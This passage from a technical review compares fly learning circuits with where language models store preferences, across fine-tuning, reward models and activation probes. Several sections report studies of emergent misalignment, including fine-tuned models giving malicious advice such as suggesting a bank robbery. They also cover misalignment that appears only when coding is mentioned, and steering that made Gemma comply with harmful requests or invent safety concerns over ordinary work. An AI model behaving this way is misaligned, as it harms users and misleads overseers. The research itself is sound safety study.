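The maps are a more serious difficulty because, with enough large-scale order, a downstream neuron could have a useful bias from the start instead of learning everything. The fly's mushroom body also has some large-scale order, though, and still learns mainly at its readout.

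### Values as many influences that depend on context

Shard theory, a different account of learned values, is less concerned with wiring. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises this proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In shard theory, a human value is a set of learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular contexts.

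For example, seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This influences later decisions in similar situations.

One way to express this idea in the notation used so far is

y = g₁(x) (w₁ · φ(x)) + g₂(x) (w₂ · φ(x)) + …

where gᵢ(x) is how active shard i is in situation x, from 0 to 1. If the g's and φ never change, this is still a readout of fixed features, because one can treat each product of g and φ as a feature. But reward in shard theory also strengthens the thoughts that led to it, which could change the g's and φ as well. Shard theory is therefore compatible with either hypothesis about storage.

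It does suggest that measuring a value in one context may give a poor estimate of its overall strength. If a person's friendship shard has an activity of 0.9 at a party and 0.1 in a business meeting, someone who studied only the meetings might conclude that the person hardly cares about friends.

### A regression that learns only its readout

Machine learning has a close counterpart to the mushroom body. In random-feature regression, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, a computer calculates many random functions of the input and learns only how to add them up. A common choice of functions is

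φⱼ(x) = √(2/M) cos(ωⱼ · x + bⱼ), for j = 1, …, M

The computer draws each ωⱼ and bⱼ at random and then leaves them alone. Given training inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, it finds the readout weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

The first term measures the errors, and the second discourages large weights. This problem has exactly one solution:

w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀy

Each row of Φ holds the features of one training input. The answers, y, affect only w. If these answers are the valences of smells, then everything the system has learned about valence is in w, and the inference from fixed features holds exactly.

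The random features still determine how the system generalises. If the ωⱼ come from a standard bell curve and the bⱼ are spread evenly between 0 and 2π, the overlap between two inputs is approximately

φ(x) · φ(x′) ≈ exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2)

Inputs one unit apart overlap by about 0.61, and inputs three units apart by about 0.01. Learning about one input therefore changes the system's output for nearby inputs but hardly changes it for distant ones. The approximation improves as M grows. When M is large, two systems with different random features will generalise in nearly the same way, much as two flies with different Kenyon cell wiring do.

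### A readout can have weights in every layer

A network can also behave like this when training adjusts all its layers. Let θ be the list of all its weights, θ₀ their values before training and Δθ the amount by which training changes them. If the changes are small enough, the trained network is close to a straight-line approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δθ

The gradient, ∇f(x; θ₀), gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. It depends only on the input and the starting weights, so training doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore a fixed set of features, one per weight, and the weight change Δθ is the readout. This is the frozen-feature regime, also called lazy training.

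A network with one weight in each of two layers illustrates the linear approximation. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, and start with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so that f(x) = 6x. The gradient of f is 3x with respect to w₁ and 2x with respect to w₂. If training raises both weights by 0.1, the approximation gives an output of 6x + 0.3x + 0.2x = 6.5x. The true output is almost the same, at 2.1 × 3.1 × x = 6.51x.

Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so w₁ changes by 3 units for every 2 units of change in w₂. Each weight's effect on the output is its change times its gradient, so the two effects are in the ratio 3 × 3 to 2 × 2, or 9 to 4. About 69% of the learned change in output therefore comes from the first layer, even though the network behaves as a linear readout of fixed features. A network can behave this way without storing its learned values in the last layer.

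The same holds in real language models. The kernel measures the overlap between the gradient features of two inputs. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) write it as a sum with one term for each layer, so any layer that training can adjust may contribute to the readout.

In a wide network, training can change the weights of early layers and shift the output while the features stay almost fixed, because many tiny changes in the features can add up. Suppose a hidden layer has 10,000 units with activities of about +1 or −1, and the output adds them up with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, chosen at random. The output is typically about 1 in size. If training shifts each unit's activity by just 0.01, or about 1%, always in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is as large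 as its typical size.

A second output with its own random weights would change by only about 0.01, because the shifts would mostly cancel. In the earlier fruit example, this would be like changing how much the animal likes fruit while barely changing its estimate of ripeness. Someone who compared the weights before and after training would find changes in the early layers and might infer that the network had learned a distributed feature. Measuring several outputs would show that the network had behaved more like a readout.

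### When the features learn too

The approximation fails when the weights change a lot. If training raises both weights in the small network by 2, the approximation predicts an output of 16x, but the true output is 4 × 5 × x = 20x. They differ because the second layer now acts on a feature that has also changed. This change in the feature is called feature learning. The gradients at the end of training differ from those at the start, so no fixed set of features describes the whole process.

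*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that in this regime the kernel moves towards the function the network is learning. Inputs that need similar answers come to have similar representations. This can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs, especially if its original features suited the task poorly. For very wide networks, the regime depends on how width relates to the learning rate and the size of the initial weights.

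Pretraining complicates the question, because fine-tuning starts from features that the network has already learned. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simple model with a pair of weights, like w₁ and w₂ above, for each input feature. They found regimes in which fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features unchanged, others in which it learns features without using pretraining, and an intermediate regime in which it reuses the old features and also refines them. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers helped produce this combination, which worked best when the new task relied on some of the pretrained features.

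The same initial settings also affected how well image classifiers and small transformers generalised after fine-tuning. Two networks with the same architecture and training data could therefore store what they learn differently if engineers set their weights differently before pretraining.

### Transformers with random interiors

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how much a transformer can do if its interior stays random. They froze all the attention modules and perceptrons at their random starting values, and trained only the input weights that turn tokens into vectors and the output weights that turn vectors into predictions. The networks had two layers and represented each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers.

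The tasks were adding numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives the accuracy on test examples.

| Task | All weights trained | Input and output weights trained | Only output weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
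| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The middle column shows that networks with a random interior can do some complicated computations. But the last column, where the results were much worse, is the closer match to the fly, which learns mainly after its expansion. On modular addition, a network that learned only its output weights got 48% of its training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

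Training the input weights changes which random features the network uses. Zhong and Andreas found that this training steers activity into a small subspace where the random interior already happens to perform a suitable computation. In the modular addition task, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance in the token vectors, compared with 42% in a fully trained network. The mushroom body's random layer does roughly the opposite, helping by spreading activity over many dimensions.

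Networks with random interiors also stored arbitrary facts poorly. When smaller networks had to memorise up to 262,144 associations between numbers, fully trained ones learned 80.5% of them and those with random interiors learned 4.5%. The fully trained networks stored 2.9 bits per trainable weight, and the random ones about 0.4. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trainable weights predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The language models people use depend on features built by training, so a theory of random features can't describe them from the beginning of pretraining.

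A later result shows that a system's learned behaviour need not be stored in its weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make an entirely random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts an answer by averaging known answers, giving more weight to those from similar inputs. The information about the task is in the prompt, and the network only provides a way to use it.

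### Learned features with a faulty readout

A network can contain useful features even when its behaviour suggests that it lacks them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images, so the classifier could often get the answer right from the background alone. Its lowest accuracy on any type of image was 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its lowest accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a classifier trained on birds without backgrounds.

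The classifier had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the features and retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the background didn't predict the bird. This matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests. Although training had shaped every layer, changing the readout was enough to correct much of the unwanted behaviour.

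This works only if the network has learned the right features. In another experiment, the top half of each image contained an easy clue and the bottom half a harder one. When the easy clue always gave the right answer in training, the classifier relied on it completely and got every image wrong when the clues disagreed. A new readout could still recover the harder clue when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

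Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. It could improve accuracy for the worst-affected groups, but the classifiers remained susceptible to misleading features. If an unwanted preference in a language model behaved similarly, retraining the last layer might reduce it without removing it.

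### Which regime describes fine-tuning?

Pretraining clearly involves feature learning, but fine-tuning changes a model much less and might stay in the frozen-feature regime. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often stayed in this regime if each input came with a meaningful prompt. Some tasks didn't follow this pattern, and the experiments used a single model with only a few training examples per task.

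Engineers can also push a model towards this regime. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. They measured the gap between the trained model and its straight-line approximation with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. A moderate penalty reduced the gap from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 80%. A penalty five times as strong reduced the gap to 0.11, but accuracy fell to 75%.

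For larger models, the answer seems to depend on how they were trained. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared six published models with their straight-line approximations. Four had been trained by reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The KL divergence between these models and their approximations was between 0.04 and 0.13. The other two had been trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and their divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

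The training method may not be the only cause of this difference. The models learned from different data, and any model that has moved less from its starting point is easier to approximate with a straight line. But the number of changed weights doesn't explain the pattern. One supervised model kept about 70% of its weights unchanged but had the largest divergence, while one reinforcement-learning model kept only 46% unchanged and had a divergence of 0.13.

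The frozen-feature regime also limits what a model can learn. Reinforcement learning mostly improved the models on problems they could already solve, because their existing features suited those problems. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hard problems for much longer, the frozen-feature approximation began to fail. The model then solved more problems that it previously could not, but gradually forgot how to solve easier ones.

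Post-training usually combines supervised and reinforcement learning. If preferences follow the same pattern, the supervised stage might change a model's features, and the reinforcement stage might mainly change how its choices depend on them. But a reward for a correct calculation differs from a reward for an answer that people like, so experiments on preferences would have to test this guess.

Supervised fine-tuning may begin by changing the readout. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

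The same thing happened with a model trained on English and French. During fine-tuning on English alone, its written French deteriorated before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only later. Before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered its French immediately when the researchers put French back into the training data. A model that no longer shows a preference may likewise retain the features behind it.

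The fast loss occurred because training consistently pushed the models to stop producing the deleted rules. It took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The slow loss occurred because random variation between batches of training data made the weights wander, which degraded the features over a time proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, the fast loss would take ten times as long and the slow loss a hundred times as long. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights could delay or prevent the slow loss. The slow loss resembles the drifting responses in the mouse's piriform cortex.

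However, the straight-line approximation can fail even when features are stable. Luo and colleagues' approximation matched their full model's timing only for the lowest-level rules of the grammar. For higher-level rules, the full model's representations were still intact, but its behaviour changed in a way the approximation didn't capture.

Small changes in the weights don't guarantee stable features either. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) notes that such changes could in principle alter the kernel, so it measures the kernel directly in a model with 8 billion weights. The kernel changed early in training by an amount that depended on the task, so the frozen-feature regime was a useful but inexact approximation in that model.

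How stable features appear can also depend on how they are measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared models' activity before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.96 for the raw activity, but fell as low as 0.56 for the lists of features produced by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The differences were greatest in the deeper layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in later layers, using a measure that doesn't need such a dictionary.

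A high cosine similarity can hide an important change. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second number has reversed its sign. If that number represented whether the model favoured a task, the preference would have reversed while the overall activity looked almost the same. A sparse autoencoder can instead make an unimportant change look significant, because a feature near its threshold may switch on or off after a tiny change that has no effect on behaviour.

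## Which weights change when a language model learns preferences?

Fine-tuning can reshape a model's features or leave them almost unchanged, so we need to ask which weights change when a model learns preferences. The parts that engineers build as readouts are the first place to look, since they most resemble the connections onto the fly's output neurons.

### Parts built as readouts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They usually start from a language model. As *Reward Modeling* (2025) explains, they remove the output matrix that produces words and put a single linear layer in its place:

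r = w · h(x)

Here h(x) is the model's final vector after it has processed a prompt and an answer, and w is the scalar head, which turns that vector into a score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the predicted chance that people prefer answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the prediction is 73%.

The head is a readout, but training usually changes the layers beneath it too. A head on a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, while those layers may have 8 billion.

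The layers beneath also carry values from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same tendency across ten leading reward models and in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. It also persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. Reward models with different pretraining therefore learn different things from the same data, unlike flies with different random wiring, which should learn much the same thing from the same lesson.

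Some reinforcement learning methods add a value head, which estimates how much reward the model can expect from an unfinished answer. Training then favours answers whose reward exceeds the estimate. GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, has no value head. It samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

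Neither head is normally part of the model that people use. What remains is the effect of the reward on the language model's probabilities. In theory, training on a reward r changes the probability of answer y to prompt x from π_old to

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 2. That answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The formula specifies how the model's behaviour should change, but many different weight changes could produce that behaviour.

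The output matrix stays in the deployed model. Its row for each token, u_t, gives that token the score u_t · h. But the model uses the same matrix for every word in every context, so it is a poor place to store most preferences. Suppose a model learns to decline dangerous requests with an answer that begins "Sorry". Making that word more likely in every context would also put it into emails that need no apology. The row for "Sorry" can favor the word specifically for dangerous requests only if h already has a feature that distinguishes them from harmless ones.

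### Moving a tuned model's activity into its base

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the effects of preference training in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. He compared the pretrained version with the instruction-tuned one on 80 pairs of answers, in which people had marked one answer as more helpful or less harmful. For each pair he measured

Δ log p = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

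He then replaced the pretrained model's activity at one layer with the tuned model's activity and measured Δ log p again. Replacing activity in the middle layers raised Δ log p most, while replacing it in early or late layers had little effect. At layer 9, four directions that accounted for about 15% of the variance in the tuned activity restored as much of the preference as the full replacement.

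The layers above the replaced one still had their pretrained weights, yet they could convert the tuned activity into a preference for the better answers. This suggests that much of the readout existed before tuning.

This does not show that the weights changed mainly in the middle layers. The activity at layer 8 includes whatever the earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so it would carry the effects of changes in any of them. The weak effect of replacing the late layers' activity is puzzling. If the replacement covered every token, replacing the last layer's activity should have given the pretrained model nearly everything the tuned one had computed.

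A regression that discards weak predictors kept only layer 8, but its coefficient was negative. A larger difference between the two models at that layer went with a smaller gain. The comparison also covers everything instruction tuning teaches, including how to hold a conversation.

### How many weights change

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is a more direct test. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* for ten published models, several of them trained on human preferences. Reinforcement learning appeared to leave between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

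Nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, so they did not form a readout at the top of the network. The changes were also close to full rank, meaning they affected almost every direction a matrix can act on. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and allowed only these weights to change, they got almost the same model.

Preference learning sometimes changes most of a model's weights. DPO left 81% of one model's weights unchanged when supervised training on similar data had come first, but only about 7% when it had not. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model would already write.

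Later work found that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change is visible in this format only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so a visible change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. In their experiments, about 99% of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards.

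Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the before-and-after comparison with a test designed for this format. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, still far more than supervised fine-tuning did. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But rounding doesn't explain the whole pattern, because separate training runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of each matrix.

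*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes in two such models are nearly perpendicular. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because perpendicular changes can affect the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. *Sparsity Curse* also found most changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found them spread evenly across layers.

Both patterns are evidence against a preference being stored only in the last layer. They don't rule out the readout hypothesis, because in the frozen-feature regime a readout can have weights in every layer. Choosing between the hypotheses requires measuring several kinds of behaviour, ideally after training the model on only one of them.

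### Narrow training that changes broad conduct

Emergent misalignment provides such a test. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

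The effect varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four large models it tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o but found it inconsistent across a wider range of models.

A very small change to the weights can be enough for a model to learn preferences. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable adapter to some of its matrices. An adapter of rank 1 changes a matrix W to W + b aᵀ, which adds a single direction, b, to the model's activity. This is the same kind of edit as the earlier one to attention heads. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, the adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix.

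Wang and colleagues describe work in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. Probably the rest of the model could already give malicious answers, and the adapter made it do so more often. It is hard to see how one added direction could create a new way to answer questions about medicine, money and politics.

### Evidence for a persona that already existed

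Wang and colleagues tested this idea with a sparse autoencoder. They built its dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They then measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the model with the 1,000 that had increased most.

One feature had an especially strong effect. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies one that would give such answers, along with the rest of that persona's behaviour.

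Fine-tuning also weakens features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that activity fell most in a feature associated with the default assistant. This feature is most active at the marker that opens each assistant turn. Restoring the feature brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model.

Wang and colleagues also nearly eliminated the misalignment by training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, and training it on correct health advice worked almost as well. The original fine-tuning probably hadn't destroyed the features behind good behaviour, because so little training would be unlikely to restore them.

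However, the dictionary comes from activity before fine-tuning, so it can describe changes only in terms of old features. A new feature might go unnoticed or look like a mixture of old ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on this dictionary. A model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

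### A new readout or a changed feature?

Training on code alone doesn't determine where the change will occur. For example, suppose a toxic persona feature has strength p, normally 0.1. A model's tendency to write insecure code is 3p, and its tendencies to give bad medical advice and to express hostile opinions are each 2p.

| | Insecure code | Bad medical advice | Hostile opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
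| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raise the weight for code from 3 to 30 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raise the persona, p, from 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Both changes fit examples of insecure code equally well, but only a change in the shared feature produces emergent misalignment.

Which change occurs seems to depend partly on how freely training can adjust the weights. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks, then asked it questions unrelated to code.

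| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

When they trained all the weights instead, the rate over four runs was 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't easily form a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the persona instead, while training with more freedom can find a narrower solution. The table reports one run per rank, and the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely. Two smaller models showed no such trend.

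The weight changes fit this account. Drake and Eberstadt found a persona direction by comparing activity on misaligned and aligned answers. The rank-32 adapter's changes pointed along this direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict. The figure was 1.7 times after training on secure code and 1.4 times when they trained all the weights on insecure code. A classifier could also detect the direction in the pretrained model. But the changes were not concentrated in this way along a second persona direction, which they built without using any misaligned models.

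Openly harmful training data gave a different result. Training all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, and training an adapter made about 25% misaligned. Deleting the first model's own persona direction from its activity cut its rate from 21% to 10%, so something else also contributed. Steering the model away from the persona during training raised the rate from about 19% to 28%, so the model apparently learned the same behaviour another way.

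The shared feature may instead be a family of related features. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for directions in which activity varies strongly anyway, the largest cosine similarity between any two was 0.27.

Models trained on different data can also share parts of the network involved in misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a smaller Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They identified the five attention heads in each copy that most moved activity in a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the original model's output.

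| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The heads' outputs also depend on earlier layers, so restoring those outputs undoes more than the changes to the heads' own weights.

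Emergent misalignment looks more like a change in shared features than a new readout for one behaviour. But training may mainly make existing features more active, and the weights that do this can act as a readout of earlier layers. In a rank-1 adapter, the vector a detects a pattern in existing activity, and the vector b adds a direction that many later computations use. The fly has less room for such side effects because each dopamine neuron changes synapses only within its own compartment.

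Training can also tie the change to a context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned on standard questions but became misaligned when the prompt mentioned coding. In the equation for shard theory, this would be a change in g(x), which determines when an influence is active.

### Do ordinary preferences move together too?

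Developers don't normally train assistants on deliberately bad advice, so emergent misalignment may be a poor guide to ordinary post-training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, through training. At each stage, the researchers gave it 43,960 requests that implicitly required a choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, and used its answers to rank 265 values.

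The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning, which made the model prioritize safety more, and DPO, which partly reversed this. The final reinforcement learning stage changed the ranking little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

Many values changed together, mainly because they all involved refusing requests. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed requests and answers involving refusals. This pattern is expected if training changed a few shared features instead of 265 separate readouts. But the study compared behaviour and activity, not weights, and a change to a single readout for refusal could also have shifted many of these values at once.

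The researchers then tried to predict the changes from the training data. They built a direction for each value from the model's activity on example answers, and measured how far the training data pointed along it on average. The predicted and actual changes usually correlated positively, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". For supervised fine-tuning, a separate model that only compared the meanings of texts predicted the changes better than Olmo's own activity did. For a narrow set of buggy code, Olmo's activity was the better predictor, since the coding requests contained no sign of a change in values.

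One failure shows why such predictions are hard. The method predicted that DPO on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness would make Olmo safer, because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Olmo became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than those it would have written by itself.

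## Where do a language model's preferences appear in its activity?

The experiments on weights suggest that preference training often strengthens or redirects features a model already has. If so, we should be able to detect a signal for the model's preferences while it runs. The signal should predict what the model will choose, and raising or lowering it should change the choice. The fly's output neurons meet this standard, since activating them is enough to attract or repel an untrained fly. Researchers have found several candidate signals in language models, but not all of them measure preference.

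### From choices to a preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests, then showed each model two tasks at a time and let it pick one to complete.

They then turned these choices into a utility for each task, a method they took from *Utility Engineering* (2025). It assumes that task i has an average appeal μᵢ, which varies from one choice to the next with variance σᵢ². The chance that the model picks task i over task j is then

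P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the first task 84% of the time. A computer finds the values that make the observed choices most likely.

This only works if a model's choices are fairly consistent, and they seem to be. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted this way predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models and four subjects.

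Next, Gilg and colleagues gave the model one task at a time and recorded its activity x at the token that ends the user's turn. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility:

μ̂ = w · x + b

The list of weights, w, is the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

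### Liking a task or recognising its subject

A probe could predict well without detecting any preference. If a model likes writing fiction and avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects fiction and harm will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text means. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the first for both models, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training.

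More convincing tests keep the task the same and change the preference. When the researchers told the model that it adored or hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma, the task matching that subject had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

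The researchers also asked Gemma to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic and supplied an answer that carried out each one. The table shows how much higher the harmful version scored than the harmless one.

| | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

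Only the preference vector's score reversed, and only in Gemma at the end of the answer. In Qwen, or at the end of the request, the gap shrank but kept its sign.

Like a fly's output neuron, the preference vector scores very different inputs on a single scale. But a fly's synapses change when it comes to dislike a smell, whereas Gemma's scores can reverse from one prompt to the next without any change to its weights.

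### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activity at the first task's tokens and subtracted it from the activity at the second's. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers, with 150 pairs of tasks. At a strength of 6% of the activity's average size, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the first task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

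Pushing only one task produced about half the swing. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down could stop the model from choosing it, but pushing one up raised its chances only a little. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly, which would leave little room to raise them.

The same direction affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout the text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some ordinary requests and invent safety concerns. Subtracting it only from the relevant part of a harmless business document made Gemma raise ethical objections 49% of the time, although it normally raised none. These broad effects fit the distributed-feature hypothesis better than the readout hypothesis.

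Steering barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's. The swing in choices was about 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks at each layer. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, which may weaken the effect of pushing one direction at one layer. Still, this is another case where a researcher can decode a quantity well without being able to control behaviour through it.

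How researchers find a direction may also matter. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) used the difference between a model's average activity for pleasure and for pain. Small pushes along this direction barely changed the model's decisions, and large ones changed them only modestly. Gilg and colleagues instead fitted their direction to the model's own choices.

### Why prediction and steering work best at different layers

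The probe predicts Gemma's preferences best at layer 32, but steering works best at layer 23. Steering changes the activity at the tokens that describe the tasks, while the probe reads the activity at the token that ends the user's turn. Attention modules have to carry information from the task tokens to that later token.

To test this, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order and then in the reverse order. They copied the activity at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other and checked whether the model now chose the other task. The result depended strongly on which layer's activity they copied.

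| Layers | Effect on Gemma's choice |
|---|---|
| 17–26 | Steering the task tokens works, most strongly at layer 23 |
| 28–34 | Transplanting the end-of-turn activity reverses more than half of choices |
| 35 and later | Transplanting has almost no effect |

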